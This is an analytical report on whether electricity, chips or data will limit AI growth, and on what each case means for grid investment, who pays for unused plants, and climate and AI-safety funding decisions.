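In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned builders in three west London boroughs that some large housing projects might not get a grid connection until 2035. Data centers, attracted by the fiber-optic cables along a motorway, had taken much of the spare capacity. Grid companies later found ways to connect smaller projects sooner, so the wait for many homes would be shorter than the authority had warned.

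US figures show long delays but don't separate out the effect of data centers. PJM (2025) counted more than 46,000 megawatts of approved power projects that developers had not yet built, and blamed permits, supply chains and changing costs. NERC found that at least 390 of nearly 900 planned transmission projects were behind schedule. Permits were among the most common causes, and many of the projects would have been late even without AI.

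Equipment shortages affect some projects more than others. Wood Mackenzie estimated that supply in 2025 would fall 30% short of demand for large power transformers and 10% short for the smaller ones that serve streets and buildings. Data centers, power plants and wind farms compete for the large ones. A family installing a heat pump is more likely to wait for a small transformer or an electrician. Contractors report losing electricians to data center sites that pay more, but these reports don't show how many homes or factories were finished late as a result.

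### Making large users pay

Some utilities now have special tariffs that require data centers to pay for capacity even if they don't use it. Since 2025, AEP Ohio has made new data centers pay for at least 85% of the power they request, for up to 12 years. The requests it was considering then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. The rule made it expensive to reserve power in several places at once, and it protects other customers if a data center closes early or never opens.

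A minimum payment doesn't stop a data center from raising the price of capacity for everyone else. Google, Meta and Microsoft promised at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from such increases. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because data centers and households buy capacity in the same auction. Bowring wants data centers to arrange their own generation or buy new supply through separate auctions with 15-year contracts.

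Bring-your-own-power rules work only if the generation is new. Even a new plant uses a turbine and workers that a utility might have wanted, so these rules protect bills better than they protect other construction projects.

PJM has proposed a one-time "backstop" auction to fill its shortfall of about 6.8 gigawatts. The auction's success depends on states keeping the costs off ordinary customers' bills (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). In November, consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its regular December auction until it had removed data centers from the demand forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

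Flexible demand can also protect other customers. PJM dropped an earlier plan for flexible connections after widespread opposition and is now developing another, called "Connect and Manage". Texas has already given ERCOT the power to cut off new large users to prevent a grid emergency. ERCOT assumes this will reduce the growth in peak demand by 84%, according to Brooks and colleagues. If that is right, Texas needs far fewer new power plants than its planned data centers would otherwise require. But the reduction depends on data centers cutting their use quickly when the grid is most strained, even though their computing may be worth far more than the electricity at those times.

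### What would keep its value if AI slowed down

A power line between two regions is useful whether the electricity goes to data centers, factories or electric cars. NERC counted 41,000 miles of high-voltage lines under construction or planned for the next ten years, up from about 28,000 a year earlier. Most of the added miles were still only planned, so a slowdown in AI could lead utilities to cancel lines that other customers would have used. A line that serves only one remote data center is riskier because other customers may have to pay for it if the data center closes.

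Transformer factories and trained workers are useful for more than data centers. Grids need new transformers anyway, to replace old ones and connect wind and solar farms, and an electrician who has wired a data center can also work on a hospital or a factory.

The value of a private gas plant depends largely on whether it can connect to the grid. At PJM's latest price, each megawatt of accredited capacity earns about $119,000 a year, plus whatever the plant makes by selling electricity. The capacity payment alone is 6% or 7% of the cost of building a megawatt of piston engines. If its data center closes, an off-grid plant earns neither kind of income unless it joins the same grid connection queue as everyone else and gets through it. Its owner could sell the engines for use elsewhere, but would lose most of what it had spent on the foundations and the gas pipeline.

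## What a data or chip limit would do to energy demand and infrastructure plans

If electricity is the tightest limit on AI, data center developers will want every power plant that utilities can connect. If chips or data run short first, utilities may build plants and power lines that nobody needs for years, and their other customers may have to pay for them. If chip sales slow sharply, the data center growth that US utilities forecast in 2025 still looks plausible, but the larger plans of 2026 would leave well over 100 gigawatts of capacity without chips to run.

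### Turning chips into gigawatts

AI data centers can't use more power than their chips and the equipment around them draw:

maximum demand = number of chips × rated power per chip × overhead

Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5 covers the overhead. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300 chips, rated at 1,400 watts each:

541,000 × 1,400 watts × 2.5 = 1.9 gigawatts

Epoch AI's sales estimates for all the major designers add up to 7.7 million AI chips in the first nine months of 2025, with an average rating of about 715 watts. Running them all would take almost 14 gigawatts. If fourth-quarter sales only matched the third quarter's, the whole year's chips would need about 19 gigawatts. Actual demand is lower, because some chips are not yet installed and the rest don't all run at full load. The formula also leaves out ordinary data centers, which store files and run websites.

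The chips sold in 2026 probably need about 30 gigawatts. Computing per watt improves about 40% a year, so the power needed for each year's new chips grows more slowly than their computing power. The table assumes 64% of the new chips go to the United States, the share the energy research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF) expects in 2033, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

| Yearly growth in computing power sold after 2026 | New power needed worldwide, 2027–2030 | US part |
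|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold, the recent rate | 625 GW | 400 GW |
| 1.56-fold, the rate Todd expects later in the decade | 158 GW | 101 GW |
| 1.4-fold, no faster than efficiency improves | 120 GW | 77 GW |

### How much planned supply might go unused

Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, added up US utilities' forecasts and found about 90 gigawatts of data center growth by 2030. They thought this was roughly 25 gigawatts too high, partly because a mid-2024 projection of chip shipments supported only 65 gigawatts of growth. That projection now looks too low. In the middle row of the table, US demand from AI would rise by about 120 gigawatts between the end of 2025 and the end of 2030 if every chip kept running, or by about 80 if operators retired chips after four years. The utilities' total falls between the two. Utilities could still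 build too much if many data centers generate their own power.

More recent plans are much larger. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected US data centers to add 84 gigawatts in 2030 alone. Together with SemiAnalysis's forecasts of 38 gigawatts for 2027 and 62 for 2028, that implies about 255 gigawatts from 2027 through 2030. In the middle row, there would be enough new chips to use only about 100 gigawatts of that. The other 155 gigawatts exceed the average power use of all US industry, which Ostrovsky puts at 120. SemiAnalysis bases its forecasts partly on its own model of chip supply, which must be far more optimistic than the middle row.

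Chip-based forecasts have a poor record, though. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), written for the Southern Environmental Law Center, calculated that chip factories could support only 63 gigawatts of new data center demand worldwide from 2025 to 2030. The demand forecast for the US alone would have used 90% of that. But London Economics assumed chip output would grow about 11% a year, and it left out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. By Epoch AI's method, the chips sold in 2025 and 2026 already need about 50 gigawatts. The think tank RAND extrapolated rapid growth in chip supply to get up to 327 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

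BNEF estimates that chip sales could support 207 gigawatts of new US capacity between 2023 and 2033, but expects developers to build 63 gigawatts less because of energy constraints. *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans* (Wilden, 2026) reports that Bank of America analysts also expect a shortfall, with data center demand outgrowing utilities' planned additions by more than 100 gigawatts through 2030. Most recent forecasts don't predict a surplus, though it is still a risk to plan for.

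Forecasters are revising their estimates of electricity demand both up and down. PJM cut its forecast of peak demand in summer 2027 from about 164 gigawatts to 160, according to Bloomberg's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026). EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) raised its range for data center demand in 2030 by 60%, to between 9% and 17% of US electricity. The US Energy Information Administration expects total electricity use to grow 2% in both 2026 and 2027, according to Walton's *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027* (2026). Utilities' forecasts imply growth of 5.7% a year through 2030, so most of that growth would have to come late in the decade.

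### Speculative and duplicate requests

Requests for grid connections are a much worse guide to demand than utilities' forecasts. By mid-2026, large users had asked to connect more than 438 gigawatts in Texas, where demand has never exceeded 85.5 gigawatts, according to ERCOT (2026). Nearly 90% of the requests came from data centers. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a company could join the queue by filling out an information form. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* reports that more than 300 gigawatts of the requests had no engineering studies and some lacked even a confirmed connection point. ERCOT now plans to start with projects that already have land and financing.

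Duplicate requests are harder to detect because no utility sees all of a developer's applications. Suppose a company needs one gigawatt and applies for it in five states. The queues grow by five gigawatts, although the company will build only one. If each utility gives the project a 40% chance, together they plan for two gigawatts, still twice what the company needs. London Economics notes that many utilities have little reason to question such requests, because regulators let them earn a return on what they build.

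Forecasts can also overstate how much energy a real project will use. Wilson and colleagues found that utilities' forecasts imply new demand will average 96% of its peak, but large data centers in Dominion's Virginia territory averaged 82% in 2024.

Large, well-funded projects also take time to reach their planned capacity. OpenAI's Stargate program plans more than 9 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were operating in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. Six more sites were under construction, so the gap is mostly due to timing.

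### If data runs short

A shortage of good text or feedback would affect electricity demand less directly, because training uses only part of AI's power. At OpenAI in 2025, final training runs used at most an eighth of all compute. Developers short of data might run more experiments to find methods that need less of it. But if bigger training runs stopped producing better models, companies would have less reason to keep expanding their research clusters.

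People could still use existing models more. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. The world has only about eight billion people, so ChatGPT can't grow twentyfold again, and most further growth has to come from heavier use. Kauf (2026) calculates in *Powering the Digital Economy* that data centers already use enough electricity to generate more text in a year than all the world's adults could read. The IEA's projections of further growth therefore depend on new uses such as AI agents, which need far more energy per request.

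Efficiency gains would counteract that growth. If efficiency improves 40% a year and operators keep replacing their chips, their power use stays constant only if their computing work also grows 40% a year. The table starts from 60 gigawatts at the end of 2026. It assigns half of that to research, matching OpenAI's share in 2025, and assumes that research never needs more than its 30 gigawatts.

| Yearly growth in the compute used to run models | Power for all AI at the end of 2030 |
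|---|---|
| 2.6-fold, the recent growth of all AI compute | 390 GW |
| 1.8-fold | 110 GW |
| 1.4-fold | 60 GW |

In the top row, the world would still have to add more than 80 gigawatts a year, so a data limit would not end the power shortage. In the bottom row, almost every power plant planned for AI after 2026 would be unnecessary. The outcome depends on whether agents keep spreading when models stop improving, which is very hard to predict. Demand would probably also be less concentrated, because running a model takes far fewer chips in one place than training it.

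### Who pays for unused plants

If demand fell short, companies would first cancel gas plants and power lines they hadn't started building, along with conditional deals for small nuclear reactors. Finished gas plants would run less often or replace older coal plants. Wind and solar farms would keep running because they need no fuel. Emissions and wholesale power prices would probably fall, but someone would still have to pay for the construction.

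| Arrangement | Who bears most of the loss |
|---|---|
| Regulated utility builds for expected demand, without a special contract | The utility's other customers |
| Data center signs a minimum-payment contract | The data center until the contract ends, then other customers |
| Independent company builds a plant to sell into the market | Its shareholders and lenders |
| Data center pays for an on-site plant | The data center company and its lenders |
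| AI company signs a firm contract for wind or solar power | The AI company, if it has to resell the power for less |
| AI company signs a conditional deal for a future reactor | The reactor developer, if the AI company withdraws |

Minimum-payment contracts often end long before a power plant wears out. London Economics estimates that a data center lasts about 15 years and a gas plant 30 to 40. It also quotes the head of the power company NextEra, who estimated in 2025 that a new gas plant would cost $2,400 per kilowatt, three times as much as in 2022.

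Suppose a utility builds a one-gigawatt plant at that price and spreads the $2.4 billion over 35 years. Under terms like AEP Ohio's, a data center pays for 85% of the capacity for 12 years and then leaves. It has paid for 29% of the plant (12/35 × 85%), or about $700 million. Other customers must cover the remaining $1.7 billion, before interest, unless a new customer needs the power.

Utilities increasingly ask developers for deposits or letters of credit, which are a bank's promises to pay if the developer doesn't. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite Switch, a data center company that arranged a multibillion-dollar letter-of-credit facility in 2026. Such guarantees protect other customers if a developer goes bankrupt, but only up to the amount guaranteed. Utilities in Virginia have proposed separate rates for large users to keep the cost of serving them off household bills, according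 to Thomson Reuters.

### The gas plants of 2000 and the reactors of the 1970s

US power companies built roughly 200 gigawatts of gas plants in the first half of the 2000s, but demand then grew more slowly than they had expected and gas became expensive. In 2005, the country's combined-cycle gas plants produced only about 35% of what they could have running nonstop. Most of the surplus proved useful over the next decade, as fracking made gas cheap and utilities began closing coal plants, and by 2015 these plants were producing about 56% of their maximum.

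Investors bore much of the loss because independent companies owned many of the plants. NRG and Mirant filed for bankruptcy in 2003, and Calpine in 2005. Most of the plants kept running under new owners or after the companies had reduced their debts.

Customers did worse in Washington State, where a public agency began five nuclear reactors in the 1970s to meet demand that never came. It completed only one. Some customers in the Pacific Northwest still pay for reactors that never produced electricity, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). Local utilities had promised to pay for two of the reactors whether or not they received any power. In 1983, the state's highest court ruled that many of them had lacked the authority to make that promise, and the agency defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.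 A minimum-payment contract therefore protects other customers only if courts will enforce it and the buyer can pay.

AI companies would have a harder time waiting for demand to recover than the owners of gas plants did. A gas plant can stand partly idle for ten years and still be useful, but the chips in a data center would be obsolete by then.

### What scarce chips do to other industries

A chip shortage may reduce AI's demand for electricity, but it also makes other products more expensive. By March 2026, phone makers had ordered processors expecting sales to rise slightly that year, but Chiam and colleagues already expected expensive memory to reduce sales. Nvidia's new Vera processor, which works alongside the company's AI chips, comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory. That is three times as much as its predecessor had, and enough for about 190 phones with 8 gigabytes each.

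Phone and computer makers that can't get enough 3-nanometer processors can keep selling older models or move to TSMC's newer 2-nanometer process. Cars and grid equipment, such as digital meters, mostly use processors from older factories that AI companies don't need, so their makers compete with AI companies mainly for memory. Each product needs only a little memory, but manufacturers can't ship a product with a part missing, as carmakers found during the pandemic.

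Universities can adapt less easily, because researchers often need the same chips as AI companies. The 30% rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 meant a fixed research budget bought about 23% fewer hours of computing.

Chip factories also use a lot of electricity, which matters most in Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC uses nearly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, around 3 gigawatts on average. Although that includes making chips for phones and other products, it is only about a twentieth of the power needed to run the world's AI chips at full load. In South Korea, the chip complex that Samsung and SK Hynix are building at Yongin could eventually need more than 10 gigawatts. Both places import nearly all their fuel, so companies that build more factories there to ease the chip shortage could face a local power shortage.

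### How to tell which limit is holding AI back

| Sign | Power is the limit | Chips are the limit | Data is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings with power | Fill quickly | Stand empty for lack of chips | Fill slowly as companies cut orders |
| Chips already sold | Spend longer in storage | Go into use quickly | Pile up if use of AI also stalls |
| Rental prices for chips | High | High, even for old chips | Falling |
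| Resold gas turbines | Cost more than new ones | Sell at a discount | Sell at a discount |

Rental prices are the easiest of these signs to observe. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues found that prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old, and they could not find even a small group of chips to rent. This is evidence against a data limit, but it doesn't show whether the limit is chips or power, since a shortage of either makes working chips scarce.

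The time between a chip's sale and its first use is more informative. Epoch AI assumes a lag of one quarter. If the lag grew to two or three quarters while sales stayed high, the likely cause would be a shortage of power or delays in construction. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in. But one company's unused chips are weak evidence about the whole industry, and few companies publish how many they have.

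More turbines can appear on the resale market without a fall in demand. In June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported a surge in turbines offered for resale, but in September a turbine could still resell for well above the factory price. Developers with failed projects were probably selling to others that still needed power. Widespread discounts would be much better evidence of a surplus.

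In late 2026, both power and chips appear to be scarce in the United States. TSMC can't meet its orders, and turbines still sell at a premium. China has spare electricity, so chips are closer to being its only limit. A data limit would be the hardest to spot, because training runs could stop growing for other reasons, such as developers' reluctance to spend more than six months on one model. The clearest evidence would be if several developers got little improvement from much larger runs while chip rental prices fell.

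## How late arrival changes the case for climate, energy and infrastructure spending

Many climate and energy projects cost money now and pay off in the 2040s. Transformative AI may make some of them unnecessary before they have done any good if it arrives in 2030, but they will earn their ordinary return if shortages of data, chips or power delay it for decades. A delay of a year or two changes the case for most of these projects very little. The case improves much more if the shortages make it likely that a project will pay off before transformative AI arrives.

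### Why some funders discount distant benefits

Suppose a foundation pays for research that should lead to a cheaper way of making clean steel in 2045. If AI transforms the economy in the early 2030s, automated researchers might find the same method within months and for much less money, and a much richer world could easily afford to use it. Todd roughly estimates a 70% chance of transformative AI before 2036, so anyone who accepts that estimate should expect AI to make many long-term projects redundant in this way.

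Some organizations have already changed their advice or spending. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) advised people in every field to consider aiming for results sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (July 2026) announced that the organization would stop advertising mid-career and senior jobs in climate change, global health and animal welfare.

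Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker, sped up its giving to global health by raising its 2026 commitment to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to an expected rise in future donations. A secondary reason was that transformative AI could make the world so much richer that it would need less aid later. Applied to climate, this second reason favors work with quick results, but it doesn't favor abandoning climate work.

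### Why AI may not replace the work

Rethink Priorities' *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* (2025) gives the fullest reply, which is that inventing a solution is often only part of the job. HIV drugs work extremely well, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the funding and infrastructure for delivering them, and an estimated 14 million people will die as a result between 2025 and 2030. Similarly, AI might design a power line in an afternoon, but a utility would still need permits, land and construction crews, and opponents could use AI to write objections to the line.

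Waiting also has drawbacks. If funders stop supporting a field, its experts leave, and a government that wants a new reactor in 2041 has to start licensing it well before 2040. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* similarly argues that some AI safety work for late-arrival scenarios has to begin early. Carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime will keep warming the planet for centuries unless AI makes it cheap to remove.

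A reader of the Rethink Priorities article suggested the milder claim that transformative AI cuts the expected value of other work by 50% to 90%. Rethink Priorities agreed that AI could greatly reduce the value of many projects, but rejected applying the same reduction to all of them, because AI could also worsen some problems and make it more valuable to work on them.

Another reader objected that funders might move money from climate work to AI work because AI work could do more good, even if AI doesn't make climate work useless. 80,000 Hours gave this reason for changing its job board. Evidence that transformative AI will arrive late weakens that reason less than one might expect, because work on AI would be less urgent but would also have more time to succeed.

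### A project that pays off from 2041

Take a project that costs $100 million now and brings benefits from 2041 to 2070. Each year's benefits are worth $10 million in today's money, so the total is $300 million. If transformative AI arrives before 2041, the project keeps only a fraction k of that value. If it arrives after 2070, the project keeps all of it. With p as the chance of late arrival:

expected value = p × $300 million + (1 − p) × k × $300 million

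| Chance of late arrival | Research that AI could mostly redo (k = 0.2) | Power line that stays useful (k = 0.8) | Power line that an AI economy needs even more (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $84 million | $246 million | $435 million |
| 30% | $132 million | $258 million | $405 million |
| 50% | $180 million | $270 million | $375 million |
| 70% | $228 million | $282 million | $345 million |

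Suppose the donor could instead spend the $100 million on a project that brings $150 million of benefits by 2030, whatever happens to AI. The research is the better choice only if the chance of late arrival is above 37.5%. Todd puts the chance of arrival any time after 2035 at 30%, which makes the quick project better. For someone who thinks physical limits raise the chance of late arrival to about 50%, the research is the better choice.

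The chance of delay doesn't affect the decision on the power lines. Both lines are worth more than $150 million even if transformative AI is certain to arrive early. If an AI economy would need a line more, late arrival lowers that line's value. So for infrastructure, knowing how AI would change demand is often more important than knowing when it will arrive.

A delay of a few years also matters little if it ends before a project's benefits begin. If a shortage pushes transformative AI from 2030 to 2035, the research is worth $60 million either way, because its benefits wouldn't have begun by either date. If a shortage pushes it from the start of 2040 to the start of 2045, the research yields four years of full benefits and its value rises to $92 million. A power shortage that delays transformative AI by six to eighteen months around 2030 is therefore a poor reason to fund projects for the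 2040s, but a delay of decades, as in the "soon or much later" argument, is a much better one.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that AI kills everyone before 2041, which would make the project worthless. A 10% chance of that would reduce the figures in the table by only a tenth.

Governments can avoid deciding everything now. For a long power line, planning, permits and land usually account for much of the time but a much smaller share of the cost. A government could pay for these steps first and decide whether to build in the early 2030s, when it will know more about AI.

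### What gains value under each limit

| Type of work | Usual time to results | If power is the limit | If chips or data are the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible demand | 1–3 years | Gains most in the short term | Still saves money, but is less urgent |
| Power lines between regions | About 10 years | Gain | Keep much of their value |
| Clean firm power | 5–15 years | Gains wealthy buyers | Could lose them |
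| Cutting methane leaks | 1–5 years | Gains a little, since AI companies burn more gas | Matters relatively more |
| Cleaner industry and transport | 5–20 years | Competes with AI for electricity and equipment | Matters relatively more |
| Adaptation to climate change | 1–30 years | Little change | Matters relatively more |

*Times are approximate.*

Ackva, Yang and colleagues, who advise donors at Founders Pledge, see AI demand as an unusually good opportunity to develop clean firm power, such as nuclear and geothermal plants. But in *Robust to Risk* (2025), they also point out that the political support that comes with this demand makes a donation more likely to succeed, while new money from companies makes it less important. If a grant becomes twice as likely to succeed but matters half as much when it does, its expected value is unchanged.

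Donors can still pay for what companies won't, such as independent policy research. Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, made this case in a reply to *Nuclear power advocacy an EA climate philanthropy mistake*, an essay from the effective altruism (EA) movement. The essay argued that advocacy can't do much for nuclear power because the main problem is the cost of huge construction projects. Ackva replied that costs depend heavily on policy and builders' recent experience, as China's cheaper reactors suggest. AI companies' willingness to pay for early plants supports Ackva's argument only if they sign firm contracts.

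Data center operators can also be early customers for technologies that other industries need. Axios' *Tech giants back new data center climate initiative* (2026) describes a program run by the nonprofit investor Elemental Impact to test energy storage, cooling and low-carbon building materials at data centers. Cheaper low-carbon concrete would be useful for bridges and apartment blocks even if construction of AI data centers stopped.

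If chips or data run short, AI will still need more electricity, but probably much less than current plans assume. Ackva and colleagues warn that the demand behind today's interest in energy policy "could easily fall through". If it did, a donor who had funded only power for data centers would lose both the political opportunity and the buyers.

Most of the world's climate problem has little to do with American data centers. In the same reply to the nuclear essay, Ackva put China at 35% of future emissions and the United States and Europe together at another 10% to 15%. Ackva also named China and India as the countries that matter most for cumulative emissions. Giving Green planned to put most of its 2025–26 grants into food, heavy industry, aviation and shipping, and about a quarter into clean firm power.

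Donors can choose projects without knowing which limit will hold AI back. Ackva and colleagues recommend choosing projects that won't all fail for the same reason, and giving extra weight to those that help in the worst cases. In one such case, AI arrives late and governments have meanwhile neglected the climate. Founders Pledge's *Support High-Impact Climate Solutions* recommends the Clean Air Task Force, which works on nuclear power, geothermal power and methane. Part of that work would stay valuable whichever limit delayed AI. Cutting methane is an especially safe choice because much of the benefit comes within 20 years.

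### When faster construction also speeds up AI

Faster permits help wind and solar farms, but they also help AI companies open data centers sooner. People who think developers need more time to make advanced AI safe may see that as a drawback. Coefficient Giving funds work on both AI safety and clean energy. It raised its funding for technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Another of its programs, described in *Abundance and Growth*, supports policies that make clean energy infrastructure easier to build.

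Ackva and colleagues estimate that comprehensive US permitting reform would cut emissions by about 2.8 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent through 2035, about three quarters of the near-term effect of the Inflation Reduction Act, the main US climate law. The estimate predates the 2025 cuts to wind and solar tax credits, which probably reduced the benefit of reform. Ackva and colleagues also discount the expected value of work that depends on new laws by about 43%, because Congress passes so few.

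The case for keeping AI development slow rests on the value of extra time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference, though the trade-offs could sometimes count against it. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* criticized the AI safety community for dismissing the idea without much thought. Some campaigners would use opposition to data centers to slow AI. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* proposes an alliance with local opponents, although its author doesn't consider a moratorium good policy in itself.

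Others doubt that stopping construction would gain much useful time. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national data center moratorium in March 2026. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* estimates that even a year's freeze might delay the most advanced AI by only months. Existing data centers would keep running, and companies would use the time to improve their methods and prepare power supplies for the restart. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) argues that a moratorium is a tempting shortcut that would not bring AI under democratic control.

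Keeping grid connections slow delays AI even less than a moratorium does, because AI companies can turn to on-site gas. It does more harm to clean energy than to AI, because a wind farm that can't get a connection usually doesn't get built.

The delay that faster construction could remove is fairly small. Suppose flexible connections and faster permits gave AI another 40 gigawatts by the end of 2030, raising its total from 260 to 300. If AI computing grows 2.6-fold a year:

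time gained = log(300/260) / log(2.6) = 0.15 years, or about two months

With a starting point of 160 gigawatts, the delay would shrink by almost three months. If the whole world added 100 gigawatts of power for AI instead of 50 every year from 2027, AI would have 960 gigawatts at the end of 2035 instead of 510, and the delay would shrink by about eight months. Adding power faster would barely shorten the delay if chips were the tighter limit.

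Donors can only change the chance that a reform passes. If their grants raised that chance by five percentage points, AI would arrive three or four days earlier on average, using the 2030 figures. The grants would also avoid an average of 140 million tonnes of emissions, which is five percent of the reform's climate benefit and about as much as 50 gigawatts of on-site gas plants would emit in a year.

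For someone who believes that each year of delay lowers the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, losing three or four days of delay adds about a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction, or 800,000 expected deaths among people alive today. That would probably outweigh the climate benefit.

But a year in which developers are short of electricity is unlikely to be that valuable. The shortage doesn't make anyone do more safety research, and it leaves safety researchers with less computing power. It could also move data centers to countries with weaker oversight, or leave companies with unused chips that they switch on all at once when power arrives. If the year lowered the risk by only a hundredth as much, the climate benefit would probably be larger.

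Funders who care about both climate change and AI safety can reduce the conflict between them by choosing which reforms to support. Flexible grid connections for data centers would speed up AI the most before 2030, while power lines that let wind and solar replace coal would mostly open later and serve many other customers. Rules could also give homes, factories and clean power plants priority over data centers for grid connections. Funders who want more time for AI safety can support limits on AI training, which would slow AI without holding back wind farms.
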